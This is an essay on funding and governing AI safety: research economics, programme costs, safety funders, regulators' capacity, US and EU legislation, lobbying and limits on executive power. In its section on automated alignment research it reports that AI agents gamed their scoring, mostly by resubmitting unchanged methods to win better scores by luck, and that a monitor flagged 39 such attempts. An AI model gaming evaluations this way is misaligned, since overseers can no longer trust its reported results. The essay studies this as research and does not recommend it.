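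Governments can face the same problem as companies. Suppose five countries would each receive 8 per cent of the benefit, or $80 million. None of them would pay the $100 million cost alone. If they split it, each pays $20 million and is $60 million better off, but a country that lets the other four pay is $80 million better off. They therefore need an agreement on how much each contributes. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, member countries contribute roughly in proportion to their national income.

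Some economists think the shortfall is smaller than Nelson and Arrow suggested. Nathan Rosenberg asked in 1990 why companies pay for basic research at all. Among his answers, according to a summary in AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, were that a company may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and that research can show government buyers that a company is competent. He also thought people inside a company may have their own motives. These reasons fit AI companies well. Many safety researchers want to publish, and a company that forbade it would find them harder to hire.

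Terence Kealey went further in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), which claims that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Kealey's reading as wide but perhaps selective. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), on American support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public funding but concludes that the evidence supports the usual view that markets alone would invest too little in scientific and technological knowledge.

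Kealey worried, among other things, that public money displaces private money. This is a real danger for research that companies would have funded anyway, such as making chatbots more accurate. The objection is much weaker for research that no company wants to pay for, because there is little private money to displace.

Even where the argument works, it does not show that the money has to come from a government. Arrow himself concluded that research needs finance from the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", and a rich enough charity would meet that condition.

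### What earlier programmes cost

| Programme | Cost at the time | In today's money | Share of spending or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | About $33 billion | 1% of US federal spending and 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | About $147 billion | 2.2% of US federal spending and 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
| Human Genome Project, US funding, 1990–2003 | $3.7 billion | About $7 billion | About 0.02% of US federal spending in 2003, the peak year |
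| Large Hadron Collider at CERN, approved 1994, first run 2008 | About 4.3 billion Swiss francs for materials | Over $5 billion at recent exchange rates | CERN's whole yearly budget is less than 0.01% of its members' combined GDP |

The original costs and peak shares of the first two programmes come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress. It gives the totals as $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and prices have risen by about half since then. The genome figure is the sum of the yearly amounts in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Budget*, which leaves out a small amount for construction. The laboratory explains that the often-quoted cost of $3 billion was a projection for a wide range of genomics research, including studies of human diseases.

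Estimates of Apollo's cost depend heavily on which expenses are included and how they are adjusted for inflation. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars, about twice the figure in the table. It starts from $25.8 billion, which includes facilities, salaries and overheads, and adjusts for inflation with a NASA price index for aerospace projects. Adjusting for ordinary inflation instead would give about $195 billion.

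According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), federal research support rose above 2 per cent of American GDP during the space race but had fallen below 1 per cent by 1998.

Governments can spend on this scale, but spending doesn't guarantee success. Stine compares the two American crash programmes with federal research on energy technology, which began in earnest after the 1973 oil embargo. The energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo, and most people consider it less successful.

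She gives two main reasons. First, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one concrete goal, while the energy programme was meant to secure supplies, keep prices low and protect the environment, aims that sometimes conflicted. Second, the government was the main user of the bomb and the Moon rocket, but energy technology had to succeed in a market. In 1980 Congress created a corporation to support large synthetic fuel projects that industry would not fund itself. It closed the corporation within six years, partly because oil had become cheap again.

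AI safety has more in common with energy than with the Moon landing, because researchers disagree about what a solution would look like and private developers would have to adopt it. The treaty chip is an exception, because governments could write a specification, test whether the chip met it, and buy the chip themselves.

### What funders spend on AI safety research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs one of the largest public funds for alignment research. It launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called this a meaningful addition and compared it with about $12 million from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and DIGIT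 reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits was also available.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries.

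The government announced a second round in February, and Griffin expected it to open in the summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute was warning on its web page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led, with public, charitable and company money) | First grants February 2026 | Over £27 million | Over 60 projects on alignment |
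| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | Reported March 2026 | About £4 million | 20 projects on AI in services and infrastructure |
| US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $10.9 million | First awards for research on safe learning systems |
| Canadian government | 2024 budget | C$50 million over five years | A national AI safety institute and its research |
| European Commission | 2025 tender | Up to about €9 million | Outside help in assessing risks under the AI Act |
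| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | February 2025 | About $40 million planned | A call for technical safety research |
| Schmidt Sciences | February 2025 | $10 million | Research on the science of AI safety |
| AI Safety Fund (leading developers and charities) | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Independent safety research |
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | $25 billion, with no deadline | Health research and "AI resilience", with no published split |

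The figure for the British systemic safety grants comes from Cummings (2026), *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. The list is incomplete and counts some money twice because Canada, Schmidt Sciences and several companies also contribute to the Alignment Project.

Companies reveal little about their safety budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The following year, Fortune reported that the team doing this research had never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Anthropic's $1 billion contract with Accenture is one of the few large figures made public, and it funds checking models more than research.

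Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the programmes in the table total roughly $160 million over several years. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, they spend $160 million in about two hours.

The $725 billion is nearly five times the cost of Apollo adjusted for ordinary inflation, and more than twice the Planetary Society's higher estimate of that cost. It equals more than 2 per cent of American GDP, whereas Apollo spending peaked at 0.4 per cent. One per cent of the $725 billion would pay for another Human Genome Project.

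### Private money on the scale of Apollo

AI companies could now afford a large safety programme, whereas in 1961 it was reasonable to say that only a government could afford to go to the Moon. But shareholders accept the companies' current spending because they expect to earn it back, and the companies could not easily divert that money to work that earned nothing. The case for public money therefore has to rest on incentives, openness, independence or the need for secure facilities.

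The incentive argument still holds for research whose results a company can't sell. A company that would gain $50 million from a $100 million project should decline it, whether it has $1 billion in the bank or $100 billion. But the argument doesn't justify public money for work that makes products more attractive, which includes a good deal of safety research.

Charitable funding weakens the claim that the money has to be public. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is nearly 700 times the Alignment Project's first round, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If a tenth of such money reached safety research, it could exceed everything governments have announced. But it comes from people whose fortunes depend on AI companies, and these donors can choose which research to leave unfunded.

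The genome project offers some evidence on openness. From 1998 a private company, Celera, raced the public project and planned to sell access to its data. Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes in the public domain from the start. Celera's temporary restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30 per cent. She and Bhaven Sampat later found no important effect from gene patents on average, so the kind of restriction may matter a lot. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* also credits the public project with building support for sharing scientific data.

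Nelson argued in 1959 that universities and public laboratories were better places for basic research than companies because they were more used to publishing in full. He still thought so in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006). He added that technology advances when many people try competing ideas, so a company that owns a basic finding can hold up everyone who needs it for their own research.

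Safety methods may take longer to reach developers if the research is done in public laboratories. *Basic Research Spillovers, Innovation Policy and Growth*, an economic model of public and private research, assumes that basic research leads to consumer products faster when private companies do it. A similar delay in safety research could mean that developers received a good method only after they had built the model that needed it.

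Openness is still an argument for government-run programmes, but a government can often get it by making publication a condition of a grant. Companies publish a fair amount of safety research anyway. Some results also shouldn't be public, such as a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a biological weapon.

Independence matters most for research that could embarrass a developer. The evidence for this is better in medicine than in AI. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues pooled studies of drug and device research and found that company-sponsored work reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other work. The gap may exist because companies sponsor better products, but the usual measures of study quality did not explain it.

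Public money isn't automatically independent, though. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Independence depends on whether contributors can influence who gets grants or what the recipients publish. A research fund could pay its researchers from a central pool, as was done for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, or a government could finance the fund through a compulsory levy on developers.

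The need for secure facilities is a strong argument for public money, but only for a small part of the work. American law treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. A company can't thoroughly check whether its model reveals such secrets without help from officials who are allowed to know them. In 2025 Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. RAND's warning about the theft of model weights also supports the argument. But most safety research needs no classified information, and a company can build an ordinary secure data centre without help.

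Advocates also can't claim both openness and secrecy for the same project. Under its founding convention, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and make its results generally available, whereas the Manhattan Project developed weapons in secret. A government could fund both kinds of laboratory, but a single laboratory that worked on stolen-weapon scenarios and published everything would do neither job well.

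### A "CERN for AI"

People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. In February 2025 the European Commission applied it to a plan for several huge data centres in which European scientists and companies would train advanced models. The main aim was to help Europe compete. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank the Centre for Future Generations, gave safety a larger role. It proposed a new laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of about €30–35 billion over the first three years. That total is several times what the Large Hadron Collider's materials cost, but the average per year is less than 2 per cent of what the four technology companies are investing annually.

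Others want a single laboratory to replace competing ones. In a 2023 essay for the Financial Times, the investor Ian Hogarth imagined an "island", a highly secure site to which governments would confine the most dangerous research. He later became chair of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making such a laboratory the only one in the world allowed to build the most advanced systems. This version depends on a treaty much like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because without it the laboratory would be just another competitor.

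A more modest version would do only safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a joint project that would give many researchers the computing power and model access that universities lack. Such a project fits the economic argument best, since the five countries in the example could share the cost of results that none of them would fund alone. Unlike a European laboratory built to compete, it would also not have to train a new frontier model.

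Critics reply that safety research isn't short of money. Some leading AI researchers reportedly received offers worth more than $100 million from Meta in 2025, nearly three times the first round of the Alignment Project. A public laboratory that can't match such offers may attract weaker staff. Ho and colleagues worry instead that such a laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the developers, where they can influence real models.

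The Alignment Project's figures suggest that money is scarce as well. It funded about 60 of more than 800 applications, or roughly 7 per cent, with an average grant of about £450,000. If even one in ten of the rejected applications was good enough, funding those too would have cost another £33 million. Outsiders can't tell how good the rejected applications were, but it would be surprising if none deserved support.

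Getting access to models is a harder problem, because money alone doesn't solve it. Researchers can study models that anyone may download, but the largest developers keep their best models to themselves. A developer may fear that outsiders will leak the weights or publish something embarrassing. Ho and colleagues think a joint project would need to arrange access with the companies. If the companies refuse, a legislature could require them to cooperate, as the FRONTIER Act would for assessors.

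Safety research can also make AI more capable. The 2017 work on human preferences helped developers control their models, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people use, which brought in money for the next generation of models. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing topics such as testing and treaty verification, where success gives developers little they can sell. Some risk will remain, because people who understand a model well enough to make it safe may also see how to make it more capable.

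Public grants tend to be slow. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to its first awards, as long as Finke's estimate of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider 14 years after approving it. By contrast, Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid research in 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours.

Governments can move quickly if they relax their controls. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb three and a half years after President Roosevelt tentatively approved it. Stine reports that the first cost estimate, about $148 million, was roughly a fifteenth of the final cost, and that congressional leaders approved what amounted to unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. Most legislatures would refuse to do this in peacetime, and they would probably be right.

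### If AI does the research

Whether skilled people remain scarcer than money depends partly on how much of the research AI can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship programme.

They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, and shared the result with the rest before trying again.

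The agents had to improve a model's results on three to five public tests at once. Each test was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed. If a model was honest 60 per cent of the time and training raised this to 80 per cent, the method closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, calculated by multiplying them together and taking a root, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

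The leading method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

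Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have done better. The study shows that the agents can try far more ideas for very little money, but it doesn't show that they are better scientists.

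An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. At a guessed rental price of $3 an hour for an H200 chip, training 150 methods for half an hour each would cost $225, not counting the tests.

Computing already costs more than labour for work like this, but a small charity could pay for hundreds of such searches without government money. That would change if experiments became larger. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Suppose testing one method took 1,000 chips for a day instead of one chip for half an hour. At $3 per chip per hour, each test would cost $72,000, and 150 tests would cost $10.8 million. Studying ten failures this way would cost $108 million, three times the Alignment Project's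 first round.

Automation therefore weakens the objection that a public programme would run out of people to fund. At $4 an hour each, a government could run 10,000 agents all year for about $350 million, without hiring anyone away from a developer. But it would have to rent the agents, and probably the chips, from the companies whose models it was studying, and those companies could change the price or withdraw access.

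The study's best experiment required access to an unreleased early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so even a well-funded university could not have run it. Chen and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for the early version. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's alignment score to 65 per cent with some 2,400 training examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

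The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts, most of which resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A more serious limit is that the agents worked only on failures that existing tests can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks where people can't easily judge the work. Automated research on such tasks could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then release a dangerous model because they believed they had made it safe.

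Cheap AI agents may produce results faster than people can check them. Computing may then become the largest item in the budget, while a shortage of experienced reviewers' time limits how much anyone can rely on the research. Spending a public programme's whole budget on chips would make this worse, so the programme would also need to pay people to build new tests and repeat the most important results.

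## Whether governments can and will use these powers well

A public programme that ran thousands of research agents would still need people to check their work. A regulator needs people with the same skills to judge whether a developer's model is safe, but developers pay them far more than governments do. Even a well-staffed regulator may get its powers too late, lose them in a political fight, or use them for something other than safety.

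### Staff, money and access

Britain, the European Union and the United States each have a public body that examines advanced models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models but can't issue fines. The Trump administration recently renamed the American centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

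| Body | Staff | Money | Pay | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom 90 were technical (August 2025) | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Above normal civil service rates | By agreement with developers, often before release |
| EU AI Office | Over 140, of whom about 40 work on AI safety | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | $55,000–120,000 in 2025 job advertisements | Can demand it, including source code |
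| US centre | Very few, and no permanent director | $10 million a year | Most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 | By agreement with developers |

The EU AI Office has struggled to hire technical staff, and pay is a serious problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year, at least eight times the highest salary the office advertised. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. At least two of its staff had left for the British institute.

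In June 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament that just over 40 people worked in the office's safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 staff. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a recommendation cited by Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

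The British institute shows that a government can hire these people if it relaxes its rules. Its founders kept it out of much of the civil service bureaucracy, and it recruits people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million, nearly twice the annual budget given in Mint's *AI oversight*. The same national budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

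But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a developer could stop giving the institute access to its models. In Europe, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain could pass a similar law, and Europe could adopt Britain's hiring methods, without any scientific breakthrough.

The American centre is weaker than either, although the leading developers are American. Its annual funding of $10 million is about what Anthropic was earning every 80 minutes last summer. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

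The government could easily find the money to hire specialists. Paying a hundred of them $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is what the House's June draft would have given the centre. The House science committee also advanced a bill that month to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and would probably have to relax the pay limits too.

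Even with more staff, governments can't run tests that don't exist yet. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical tools available at the time. The policies often depended on tools that didn't exist. Many kinds of risk had no evaluations, and researchers disagreed about how far to trust the existing ones.

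Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process, and a tester who checked only the booking would miss it.

Reuel and colleagues recommended bringing more technical researchers into government. A regulator can also use outside experts. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026)). The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the office can appoint its members to evaluate a model. Panels like this and private assessors should reduce the number of specialists a government has to employ, but it still needs some of its own to tell good assessments from bad ones.

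The AI Office has at least started using its powers. In August, within four weeks of gaining them, it sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Checking the answers will take many more people than sending the requests.

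### How long a law takes

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in May 2024, and the act entered into force that August. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

AI changes faster than that. Researchers measure progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this time doubles roughly every four months, and the UK AI Security Institute published a similar estimate in May. At that rate, it would have grown about 90 times in the 26 months between the Council's approval and enforcement, for example from an hour's work to more than two weeks of full-time work.

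The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because the estimates rely heavily on software tasks and a law doesn't become obsolete every time models improve. A duty to test each new model can last for decades, although a list of specific tests may not. Taking longer also let legislators add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal came before ChatGPT, and a law passed within a year would probably have left those rules out.

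Even so, the final EU AI Act left a gap because it generally exempts testing before release. When models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear how far the act applied, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Legislatures can move faster when they want to. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, only a year after it was introduced. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. That change was law by the following August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same package banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Although the package, one of the EU's quickest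 pieces of AI legislation, mainly postponed an earlier law, it shows that legislation doesn't have to take five years.

Emergency powers are even faster. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic arrived days after Fable 5 was released, and an order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it. But these powers are useful only once officials have noticed an emergency, which requires staff and tests that governments lack.

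Legislators can also delegate rule-making, letting an agency fill in and update the details of a law. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Under the four-month doubling estimate, the tasks AI can complete would get about 70 per cent longer in three months, which is much easier for a regulator to cope with than a 90-fold increase.

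The FRONTIER Act delegates less, since officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them as training became more efficient. Its sponsors may have wanted to stop officials from extending the law to small companies.

### California's veto and the fight over state laws

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

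Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it judged models by their size rather than by how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The criticism was reasonable, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so he probably cared more about what companies had to do than about how the models were selected.

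Critics of state regulation then asked the federal government to preempt state laws, or override them with federal law. Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried another way to block state AI laws by signing Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state's law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

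The administration also put pressure on state legislators directly. Utah's HB 286, from the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

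Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't end his career, though one primary can't show what voters thought of the bill.

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Great American AI Act, a House draft released in June, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against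 it.

The FRONTIER Act replaced the draft in July. Section 9(b) would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which were the main subjects of Utah's bill. On 19 November Representative Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed.

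Suppose federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident and a state wants a report within 24. A federal ceiling would block the state's rule. Under a federal floor, the developer would have to meet the 24-hour deadline in that state, but no state could allow more than 72 hours.

A federal floor suits safety advocates because a weak federal law couldn't undo a stronger state one. It helps companies much less, since they could still face 50 sets of rules. Preemption was the main thing industry stood to gain from a federal law, so the rewrite may lose the bill votes it needs. But Congress has taken years to agree on anything about frontier models, and a ceiling that proved too low might stay in place for just as long.

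### Money and votes

Companies have spent more to influence these decisions as the stakes have risen. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Spending on this year's elections is much larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light federal regulation. He dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

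NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and its rival Public First spent more than $63 million. Public First wants stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and Amodei, so the industry was funding both sides of the argument.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
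| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, which inflates its success rate of 85 per cent compared with Public First's 59 per cent. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator who lost a seat her party had expected to keep.

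Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger about data centres. According to Crowell & Moring, one exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House.

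These results make regulation more likely, but they don't show that voters support the FRONTIER Act. Someone who opposes a data centre because it may raise local electricity prices may have no opinion about audits for biological weapons. The new majority could satisfy many of its voters by making data centres pay for their power, without addressing catastrophic risk.

Opponents also need far fewer votes than supporters. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. If Trump vetoed a bill, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. Uuk notes that Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax".

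A narrow law could still pass. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and some politicians have ignored their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He then publicly supported state AI regulation. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending.

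Some politicians may also have been slow to act because they thought it was someone else's job. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, published with a 2025 book on the risk of human extinction, says many officials in Washington believed AI companies had their systems under control. It also reports that people in the industry said regulation would fix the problem. The officials' belief is much harder to hold after this summer's break-ins.

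### When the government is the danger

A government might use strong powers over AI for its own purposes. An official who can stop any frontier model can use that power to threaten developers. The official could approve a model only if its developer agreed to build surveillance tools, or delay one because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president. Officials also learn from testing which models are best at breaking into computers, and an intelligence agency may prefer to use such a model rather than restrict it.

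Recent changes in Washington make this worry more concrete. AP reports that staff at the American testing centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

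Trump has also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, saying it would keep the United States dominant in AI. People looking for reasons to delay a model would then work close to people who want America to have it first. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, an approach that calls for secrecy and leaves decisions to the executive.

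None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both would help a centre with $10 million a year. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't check whether politics has affected its findings.

These officials already have power over AI companies under existing law. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls that Congress had not designed for the purpose to make Anthropic switch off two models. Opponents of regulation can fairly say that these officials should not get more power, but a law written for AI could replace that kind of discretion with stated grounds and limits. The usual limits are court review, an expiry date and reports to the legislature, and American history suggests that they vary a lot in strength.

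Courts can stop a president quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. But a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days, and courts couldn't normally review it before a final order. A judge could decide within days whether the Secretary had enough evidence to continue the order, so Congress could allow such a review without making emergency orders useless.

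A time limit on a power is weak if the official it restrains can easily renew the power. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter because it would require a new finding for each renewal of a final order.

Reports help only if the legislature can act on them. In August members of Congress asked why the testing centre had stopped publishing, and in November AP found that it still wasn't publishing. Congress could legally require the centre to publish, except for details that would help an attacker, and could refuse money for other programmes until the centre complied.

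Overruling a president is harder. The 1976 law originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has had to pass a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the measure, and the House failed to override the veto.

An AI law could avoid this by making a long stop order expire unless Congress votes to extend it. The president would then have to persuade Congress, while an unfairly treated developer would only have to wait for the order to expire. But a deadlock in Congress could let a dangerous model back onto the market, so the law would have to leave officials free to issue a new order if they found new evidence.

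## Where governance work is most useful

Only Congress could pass a law that makes long stop orders expire. But a law professor might draft it, and a developer's own safety team might provide the evidence that persuades a committee to adopt it.

Someone choosing a job or a donation needs to know how much one more person or dollar would change the outcome. The fact that only governments can carry out a measure doesn't answer this, so it isn't enough to show that governance work should aim at governments. For example, a bill may need a particular senator's vote, but an extra adviser to that senator changes nothing if the senator has already decided.

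### A break-even calculation

Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. The company project would add 2 percentage points to the chance that a developer adopts a safeguard that would cut the total risk from AI by 1 per cent. The government project would add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a law passes, but the law would cut the total risk by 20 per cent.

A project's value is the change it makes to the probability, multiplied by the reduction in risk if the measure happens:

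- Company project: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002
- Government project: 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002

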